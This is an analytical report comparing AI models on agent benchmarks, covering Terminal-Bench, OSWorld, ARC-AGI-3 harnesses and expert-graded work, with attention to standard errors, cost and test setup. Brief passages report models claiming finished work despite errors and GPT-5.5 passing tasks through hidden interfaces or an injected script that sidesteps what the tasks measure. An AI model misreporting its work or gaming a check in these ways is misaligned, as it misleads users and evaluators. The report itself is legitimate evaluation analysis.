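These changes helped some models more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored about 34% on version 3.0, less than a point apart. On version 4.0, Fable 5 scored 44.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. This gap is only 0.8 standard errors and could be chance, but the time limits may also have held Fable 5 back.

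### Whether Terminal-Bench 4.0 is saturated

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on version 4.0, at 67%. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called the benchmark saturated.

The top models are hard to tell apart. In Snorkel AI's separate October ranking, which doesn't include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 64.8%. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 57.9%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra is only 0.8 standard errors. But a best score of 67% leaves plenty of room for improvement unless many of the remaining tasks are faulty, so "stagnated" would describe the benchmark better. It still separates newer models from older ones, since Opus 5.5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.3 standard errors.

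A much harder test doesn't necessarily separate the top models better. Kan and colleagues recommend their own benchmark, GDPx, for its headroom. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. With 206 tasks, that 2.9-point gap is also about 0.8 standard errors.

Models with the same score can cost very different amounts to run. GPT-6 Astra's run on Terminal-Bench 4.0 cost $3,300, while GPT-6.1 Sol matched its score for $600.

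### Terminal-Bench-Science

Terminal-Bench-Science uses the same format for scientific work. Its 70 tasks come from researchers in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. In one, the agent has to use satellite images to work out how 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet drained. In another, it has to write a formal proof of a mathematical inequality.

Researchers proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers looked for ones that the best models of the time, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, couldn't easily solve. When the benchmark launched in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team reported scores of 30.0% for Opus 5, 22.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.4% for Claude Fable 5.

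Artificial Analysis published the following scores on 27 October. The standard errors come from the formula for independent scores, with 70 tasks.

| Model | Score | Gap to GPT-6 Astra in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 4 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 5 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 34% | 29 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
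| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 20% | 43 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13% | 50 | 7.0 | 7.1 |

The top three models score well within error of one another, but the drop below them is much larger than the error. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, in third place, leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 2.9 standard errors. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested scored under 10%, more than 7 standard errors behind Astra. The choice of tasks is unlikely to explain this drop. Reviewers looked for tasks that were hard for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which should, if anything, have disadvantaged later models from those two companies.

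Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* has a separate ranking of models on the same 70 tasks, with Astra at 68.1% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. Astra's two scores differ by 5 points, more than its lead over Opus 5.5 in either ranking. The harness or ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference between Astra's scores.

Snorkel AI reports a margin of 3.2 points for Astra, which is the standard error for 210 independent tasks. There were only 70 tasks, each run three times, so the standard error for a new set of tasks could be as high as 5.6 points.

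The same ranking does separate some models that are close on other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 40%, 2.8 standard errors below Opus 5.5, although Anthropic released the two models only three weeks apart. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, they were 7 points apart, or 0.8 standard errors.

Confirming a 4-point lead would take over 1,000 tasks, as on FrontierCode. Astra's run cost about $5,000 for 70 tasks, so a test with 1,100 would cost about $80,000 per model. Comparing models task by task would take fewer tasks, but probably still several hundred.

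### Length or novelty

The gaps between models on long tasks with tools probably come from what the particular tasks require, rather than from their length or the use of tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science both consist of long jobs at a command line, and all the tests for a task must pass. Yet Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got little more than half the leader's score on Terminal-Bench-Science. Programming at a command line had been a standard test for over a year, and developers had every reason to train for it, while the scientific tasks had been public for only about two months.

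This evidence comes from one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have weaker scientific knowledge. It also scored poorly on HLE-Diamond, which doesn't involve long tasks or tools. But that would also mean the gap comes from the subject of the tasks rather than their length.

Multi-step tool use separates models mainly while the tasks are new, and this advantage fades quickly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best score in Snorkel AI's ranking rose from 30% to 68% with models released within about a month of the August launch. Length remains useful because test designers can usually make tasks longer, at a higher cost, once models master the current ones.

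## Operating a computer through its screen

A computer-use agent works from pictures of a screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, whereas a command-line agent reads and writes text. The best models now tie near the maximum score on short computer-use tasks. On longer tasks their scores are lower but still close to each other, though their running time and cost can differ by a factor of two.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

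The model is given an instruction and a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset after each run. The harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a click at certain coordinates or some text to type. The harness carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches the step limit. A program then checks the final state of the machine, such as the contents of a file, usually without checking the steps that led to it.

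One task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, is to claim expenses for a conference and a talk. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, follows an agent through it:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Read the travel policy to find the account code for each type of expense |
| 10 to 102 | Looked through the inbox for receipts and read the amounts |
| 139 | Opened an old expense report to find the employee number |
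| 249 | Compared the receipts with the bank transactions |
| 274 | Ran a script that put together three attachments |
| 290 | Started to fill in the new expense report |
| 492 | Submitted the report |

The agent submitted the claim, but the location for a daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. The agent earned 76% of the marks, but the task counted as unfinished.

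Other tasks show more basic failures. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up keeps moving, so its close button is no longer where the screenshot showed it by the time the agent clicks. In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the rules partway through, and agents keep applying the old ones. One task requires an editable slide animation, but GPT-5.5 made a series of still images. In a visa application, weaker agents submitted the form without asking the user for missing financial documents.

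### OSWorld and its corrected version

The original OSWorld (Xie et al., 2024) had 369 tasks. Most of them, such as duplicating two slides, take a person no more than a few minutes. People completed 72.4% of the tasks, and the best model completed about 12.2%.

In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a corrected version of OSWorld. About ten people had spent two months fixing more than 300 problems. These included websites that had changed their layout or started to block bots, vague instructions, and checks that rejected correct work.

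| Date | Model or agent system | Score on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 (agent system) | 60.8% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent (agent system) | 90.2% |

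The 2025 scores come from XLANG Lab, the March score from the website Future Humanism, the June scores from a comparison by R&D World (2026), and the August scores from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results.

GPT-5.4 passed the human score, but that score was a weak baseline. The people in the original study were students, some of whom probably didn't know the software, and they worked on the tasks before they were corrected. By June, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were 0.6 standard errors apart. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 2.2 standard errors, although different companies ran the tests.

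Epoch AI reviewed every task and found that high scores are weaker evidence of skill at using a screen than one might expect. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. Some instructions are so ambiguous that the hardest part is guessing what they mean. For example, Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether "align the first textbox" refers to the box or the text inside it.

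About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent had to find rental cars for certain dates, but the check also required a pick-up time of noon, which the instruction didn't mention. Another check accepted any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom, even to an unreadable 10%. If agents failed every faulty task, the highest reachable score would be about 90%, which is roughly the best agent system's current score. This ceiling is approximate because agents can pass faulty tasks that have lax checks.

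An audit of failed runs also suggests that little room for improvement remains. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 57 runs that OSWorld's checks had marked as failures. In 8 of them the agent had solved the task, and in 2 the task was impossible, such as one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. If the same 17.5% of Fable 5's failures were invalid, its true score would be about 88%. The share is probably higher for a strong model, because it fails few of the tasks that are possible and correctly scored.

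### OSWorld 2.0

The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first version. The benchmark runs its own copies of email, banking and other websites, so their layouts don't change between runs. Messages can arrive in the middle of a task, and the agent can ask a simulated user for missing information.

A program checks about 27 points per task. The partial score is the average share of marks earned, and the completion rate is the share of tasks with full marks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a completion rate of 20.6%, compared with 49.5% and 13.0% for GPT-5.5. The gap in completion rates is 1.5 standard errors, so even this much harder test didn't reliably separate the two models.

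When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores on the tasks that work without internet access, and the times come from simulations. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, lists other models' scores on the same tasks, from the release of 8 August:

| Model | Partial score | Gap to GPT-6 Astra in points |
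|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 6.9 |

The standard error of a partial score depends on how much the score varies from task to task. A standard deviation of 30 points is plausible when models get full marks on some tasks and very few on others. On 108 tasks, the standard error of the gap between two models would then be about 4 points, and somewhat more on this smaller set. The top four models are therefore within one standard error of each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol is less than two standard errors behind Astra. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, which slightly inflates its score.

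Claude Fable 5.1 has a higher partial score, 77.9%, but Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading, so this doesn't show that it is better than Astra. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* compares two developers' models more fairly, with both at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.3%, a gap of 0.8 standard errors. Their partial scores, 77.7% and 69.6%, are about 2 standard errors apart, so partial credit gives stronger evidence of a difference here, as it does in the coding example.

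OSWorld 2.0 separates the leaders from weaker models much more easily. In June, MiniMax M3, Kimi 2.6 and Qwen 3.7-Plus all had partial scores of about 22%, roughly 8 standard errors below Opus 4.8.

### Vision, planning or persistence

If vision were the main limit, models that are better at finding controls should do much better on whole tasks. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill alone by having the model locate a particular control in an image of a crowded professional program. OpenAI reported 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gaps are large enough to be reliable even if the test had only 250 images.

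Astra's odds of finding the right control are 3.8 times GPT-5.6 Sol's. Converting their partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 to odds gives a ratio of only 1.4. This rough comparison suggests that much better vision brings only a modest gain on long tasks. One likely reason is that an agent that misses a button can see in the next screenshot that nothing happened and try again.

Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest decisive error in 122 genuine failures across five benchmarks. In about 39%, the agent failed to check results or react to feedback. Another 35% were planning failures, and 14% were errors in carrying out an action. Only 9 runs failed because the agent picked the wrong control or position. The most common failure was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results. However, the reviewers agreed only moderately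 on the causes, and many of the runs came from a 2025 collection. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which grades more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still lists mistaken clicks among the important failures.

A common failure doesn't separate models if they all make it equally often. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in four models' runs, and people checked the labels:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
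|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 48% | 54% | 42% | 82% |
| Stopped too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Partial score | 49.5% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 22.3% |

All four models usually stopped too early, so this failure hardly separates them. Drifting from the plan separates MiniMax M3 from the other three. GPT-5.5 had far fewer problems with the screen than Opus 4.7, but their partial scores were the same.

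GPT-5.5 had fewer such problems partly because it avoided the screen. It worked mainly through code, files or hidden interfaces in 77 of the 108 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.7. It passed a browser game task by adding a script to the page to read the pixels and press the keys. Epoch AI's criticism of the first OSWorld therefore also applies to the second.

Taking more steps doesn't seem to help much either. GPT-5.5 completed about the same share of tasks with a limit of 150, 300 or 500 steps. The models spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from and repairing errors, so they probably lack the habit of checking their work. Planning helps explain the gap between the leaders and the weakest model, but none of these skills clearly explains the small gaps among the leaders.

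Even small models can now operate the screen on short tasks. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on 52 tasks in web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 43 points below Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, lost no points to mistakes in operating the browser. Most of the remaining errors were misread values, and the models usually still reported the work as done. Artificial Analysis looked for a fair way to make the tasks harder that would separate the top models on browser use, but found none.

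### Time and cost per task

Time per task can separate models with similar scores because it can differ by a large factor even when both models succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol took 1.9 times as long per task as GPT-6 Astra. If the natural logarithm of this ratio had a standard deviation of 1 across tasks, a ratio 2.7 times the typical one would be quite normal. Even with that much variation, the standard error over 100 tasks would be 0.1, and the observed log ratio of 0.63 would be more than 6 standard errors from zero. The gap in the two models' partial scores is less than 2 standard errors.

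Speed can also affect whether an agent succeeds. The moving pop-up is hard because the screen changes while the model generates its next action, and a faster model would be more likely to click the button.

Cost can differ just as much. The table shows the June results from *OSWORLD 2.0*. The last column divides the cost per attempt by the completion rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
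|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $26 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |

The two Claude models are only 0.4 standard errors apart in completion, but Opus 4.8 cost more than twice as much. Cost is much less useful for comparing models of very different ability. MiniMax M3 has the lowest cost per completed task, but it failed more than 95% of the tasks, and its low cost doesn't help a user who needs one of those done.

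Scores at maximum effort can hide these differences. In Snorkel AI's runs, Claude Opus 5's partial score rose from 64.9% at medium effort to 77.7% at maximum. That 12.8-point rise is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores of the five models in the September comparison.

Time and cost also depend on things other than the model. Developers set their own prices, and OpenAI offers a fast mode for Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price. In Artificial Analysis's office tasks, replacing the browser with code tools cut the cost by a half to two thirds and raised the top models' scores by 2 to 3 points. OpenAI reported that Astra completed tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol on Mind2Web, a test of tasks on websites, but that figure includes the effect of a faster harness.

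Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate at each deadline, on stated hardware, along with the cost per verified success. OpenAI's launch figures include OSWorld 2.0 times only for its own models, so readers can't tell whether Claude Opus 5, which scored 2.4 points below Astra, takes 40 minutes per task or 80.

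## ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the test setup

Harness and reasoning effort have a particularly large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, which leaves plenty of room for improvement in the first and almost none in the second. On other tests, changing only the reasoning effort can change a model's score by far more than the gap between the leading models.

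### The two earlier versions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the ARC-AGI series. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, has a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. An average task takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1.

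ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the leading models. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists scores up to 20 November 2026, ten entries from three developers scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, a gap of 0.7 standard errors if the private set has 120 tasks, like the public one. The October build of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1%, which is more than 4 standard errors behind GPT-6.2 on the same assumption, so ARC-AGI-2 still separates the leaders from weaker models.

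Systems built for the foundation's yearly contest improved just as fast. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%.

Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles. In its technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent millions of such tasks, solve them and learn from the solutions that pass a check. It believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of plain numbers and correctly matched the numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt didn't mention colours.

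### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules learned so far. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is little help.

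Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. On that basis it describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, but OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for the contest. The second set is not fully private because the foundation has to send the games to developers' servers to test their models.

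### How wasted actions lower the score

The score depends on how many actions a model takes as well as how many levels it completes. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. Testers stop a run at about five times the baseline. Later levels have more weight, so in a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first three at the human baseline scores 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three, it scores 10%.

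*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model loses no points for reasoning between actions, however long it takes.

The designers expected models to keep scoring below people even after models could finish the games, because they would take more actions. But frontier models tend either to fail to work out a game's rules or to play it about as efficiently as people do. At maximum effort in the more favourable harness, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A game's score can't exceed 100%, so a more efficient model would gain almost nothing. Action counts could still separate such models after their scores no longer did.

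At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led ARC-AGI-3 with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.4%. These scores were too close to zero to rank the models.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the semi-private games at six effort settings. The "standard" harness is the same for every developer's models. The "provider adapter" uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations.

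| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Gap in points | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
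| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Chance can't explain the difference between the harnesses. With 55 games, the standard error of the 62.7% score is at most 6.5 points, and the best adapter score is 37 points higher.

The adapter changes what the model remembers. OpenAI had investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), Bigio and Sanders describe two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

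OpenAI's version kept the private reasoning and summarized the older parts of a conversation instead of deleting them, a method called compaction. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Memory matters so much here because the model has to learn each game as it plays. A model that forgets what a key does has to use extra actions to find out again, and the score falls with the square of the number of actions. If forgetting doubled the number of actions on every level, a score of 100% would fall to 25%.

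In the standard harness, Astra could carry information forward only in notes to itself, for which it invented a compact shorthand. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. A score in this harness therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes.

This may also explain why the table shows Astra doing better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Without private reasoning, a model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness passes on to the next turn. At low effort, more of the thinking could be private and lost between turns.

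### Two views of a fair comparison

ARC Prize argues that a common, minimal interface makes comparisons between developers fair, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It is also wary of harnesses because people can build their own knowledge of a game into them. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game with a specially designed harness and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way, so the harness's benefit did not carry over.

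OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people get in its products, because it trains its models to work with those settings. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about ARC-AGI-3, so the objection to specially designed harnesses doesn't apply to them.

François Chollet, who created the series, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said general settings available to every customer are acceptable but harnesses made for the benchmark are not. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers makes scores harder to compare, but said this was acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses.

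The adapter better shows what a customer can get from a model. The standard harness gives every model the same interface, but this doesn't isolate the model's ability, because the harness discards earlier reasoning, and models trained to rely on that reasoning lose more as a result.

Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score answers neither question. OpenAI's launch table for Astra made this comparison, listing 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the comparison with Sol spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage.

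Astra is still clearly better than both models. In the standard harness, it leads Sol by 55 points rather than 92. With retained reasoning and compaction, it leads by about 62 points, although Sol's score there comes from the public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports Opus 5 only at high effort because there was little time for testing. At that setting in the standard harness, Astra leads Opus 5 by 25 points, which is at least 2.7 standard errors but only about a third of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table.

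The order of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. Opus 5 led by 22 points in the official harness. With OpenAI's settings, Sol scored 38.3%, above Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder, so it is unclear which model this comparison favors.

Opus 5 might also score higher with a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness. If that score is from the public games, it is weak evidence, because anyone can study those games in advance. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

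By late November, several models on the results list had scored near the maximum, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The 2.3-point spread between these three is smaller than the 3.2-point gap between Astra's best and worst adapter scores, so these results aren't enough to rank them.

The list doesn't show which harness produced each score, so larger gaps are hard to interpret too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about 2 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet scored 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and Inkling 2.6%. Sonnet may be much better at learning new games, or it may have had a better memory setup. Its score is about 10 points above Astra's best in the standard harness but 26 points below Astra's at maximum effort in the adapter, so how the two compare depends on which one Sonnet used.

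### Reasoning effort and cost

Effort made a large difference to Astra's score in the standard harness but hardly any in the adapter, where even the lowest score was near the maximum. A benchmark can therefore appear insensitive to effort only because the setup makes it too easy.

Across a wider range of tasks, effort matters a great deal. Artificial Analysis reported these results on its combined index in October 2026:

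| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

Raising the effort setting from low to maximum increases the score of Opus 5.5 by 23 points, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol by 20. By comparison, the top three models at maximum effort are within 3 points of each other. Opus 5.5 ranks first at maximum effort, but at low effort it scores just below Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, which scored 36.

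The ranking also depends on whether the tester compares models at the same effort setting or at the same cost. At maximum effort, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points but costs about eight times as much. At roughly a dollar per task, GPT-6.1 Sol leads by 20 points. Each developer defines its own effort settings, so two models at "max" may use very different amounts of computation.

More effort doesn't always raise the score. Claude Opus 5 scored lower on one coding benchmark as effort rose past medium, possibly because a model with more time makes unnecessary changes that the graders penalise. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an added message telling it to avoid excessive test files and unrelated cleanup, and it scored 53.3% on the main set of version 1.1, compared with 53.4% for Opus 5. A prompt that changed the result by one point could have decided which model ranked higher.

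Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 were cheapest at maximum effort in both harnesses, probably because better decisions meant fewer turns. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison uses the same benchmark version, test items and instructions for every model. It is best to run each model in two harnesses, a common one and its own developer's. If one model leads in both, its lead probably doesn't depend on the choice of harness. If the order changes, the results show which model is better in each setup, but not which is better overall.

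Comparing models at the same effort label is a poor method, since "max" means something different for each developer. A curve of score against cost shows which model scores higher at each budget. ARC Prize plots its results this way, using retail prices. Developers can change their prices at any time, so a report should also give the number of tokens each model used.

The rule for choosing which run to report also has to be the same for every model. OpenAI's launch figures are each model's highest score across effort settings, which favours models tested at more settings. Astra's 99.9% was the best of six adapter scores, whose median was 98.4%, while Opus 5 had only one score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so part of the difference between the best score and the median may be luck.

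Budget limits also have to be the same for every model. ARC Prize's testing policy allows at most $10,000 for a run on the semi-private games, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. If testers enforced the limit for some models and waived it for others, the scores would partly reflect the size of the budget.

Astra's twelve runs cost about $360,000 in total, so testing three models on the same grid at similar prices would cost more than $1 million. Running each model in both harnesses at one shared budget would cost far less and would still show whether the top-scoring model changes with the harness.

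## Professional work judged by an expert's standard

A program can mark ARC-AGI-3 because a model either completes a level or doesn't. Much professional work can't be marked this way. A report for a client can have correct figures and still be badly argued or too long to use, so testers have to rely on the judgement of a person or a language model. In November 2026, Epoch AI graded models on its own everyday work and found a 17-point gap between two models that roughly tie on its index of benchmarks. On GDPx, a larger test of expert tasks, the same two models ranked in the opposite order, but the difference was within measurement error.

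### Preferences, rubrics and hand grading

In pairwise grading, a judge looks at two pieces of work on the same task and picks the better one. Testers often convert the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If models A and B have the ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that the judge picks A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 100-point Elo lead over a rival wins 64% of their comparisons, and one with a 200-point lead wins 76%. The Elo formula is a response curve in which the rival model takes the place of the benchmark's difficulty. Since the rivals improve too, Elo ratings have no ceiling and can still separate models that all do better than a human professional. But the ratings are purely relative, so the best of ten unusable reports still gets a high one.

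A rubric is a list of requirements that the work should meet. Testers can score the work by the share of requirements it meets, or pass it only if it meets all of them. If the requirements are specific facts, a language model can check them. One test of this kind is APEX-Agents, which has tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) puts the best score in February 2026 at 30%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.6% on a revised version, with margins of just under 5 points. If those are 95% intervals, Sonnet 5.5 is 0.6 standard errors ahead of Opus 5.5 and 2.0 ahead of Fable 5.1. The lead over Fable 5.1 just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though the two models' intervals overlap, which readers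 often take to mean a tie.

Human grading is the slowest method, but it works for products that a language model can't judge well, such as animations. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, taking an average of 29 hours each. As Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human evaluators compare the agent's result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good.

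The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports July 2026 scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three scores are near the bottom of the response curve, but Fable 5's odds of success were twice those of Opus 4.8, and its lead is 2.6 standard errors. The best score at launch was 2.5%. The first runs had a one-hour limit and little of the software that designers use, so they probably understated the models' abilities. But Brand and Burnham report that the best score in February was only 4% with a better set-up, so most of the later rise probably came from better models.

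The grading method can change the spread of scores even when the work is the same. Suppose each report has to meet 20 requirements. Model A always meets 19, model B always meets 18, and a human expert meets all 20.

| Grading method | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| All requirements met | 0% | 0% | none |
| At least as good as the expert's report | 0% | 0% | none |
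| A against B, with a judge who picks the better report 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 191 Elo points |

If the judge were more attentive and picked the better report 90% of the time, the Elo gap would double to 382 points, even though neither report had changed. An Elo gap depends on how consistently judges notice a difference, so a small but obvious flaw can produce a large gap.

### GDPval, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf

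GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons, compared with 71% for GPT-5.2.

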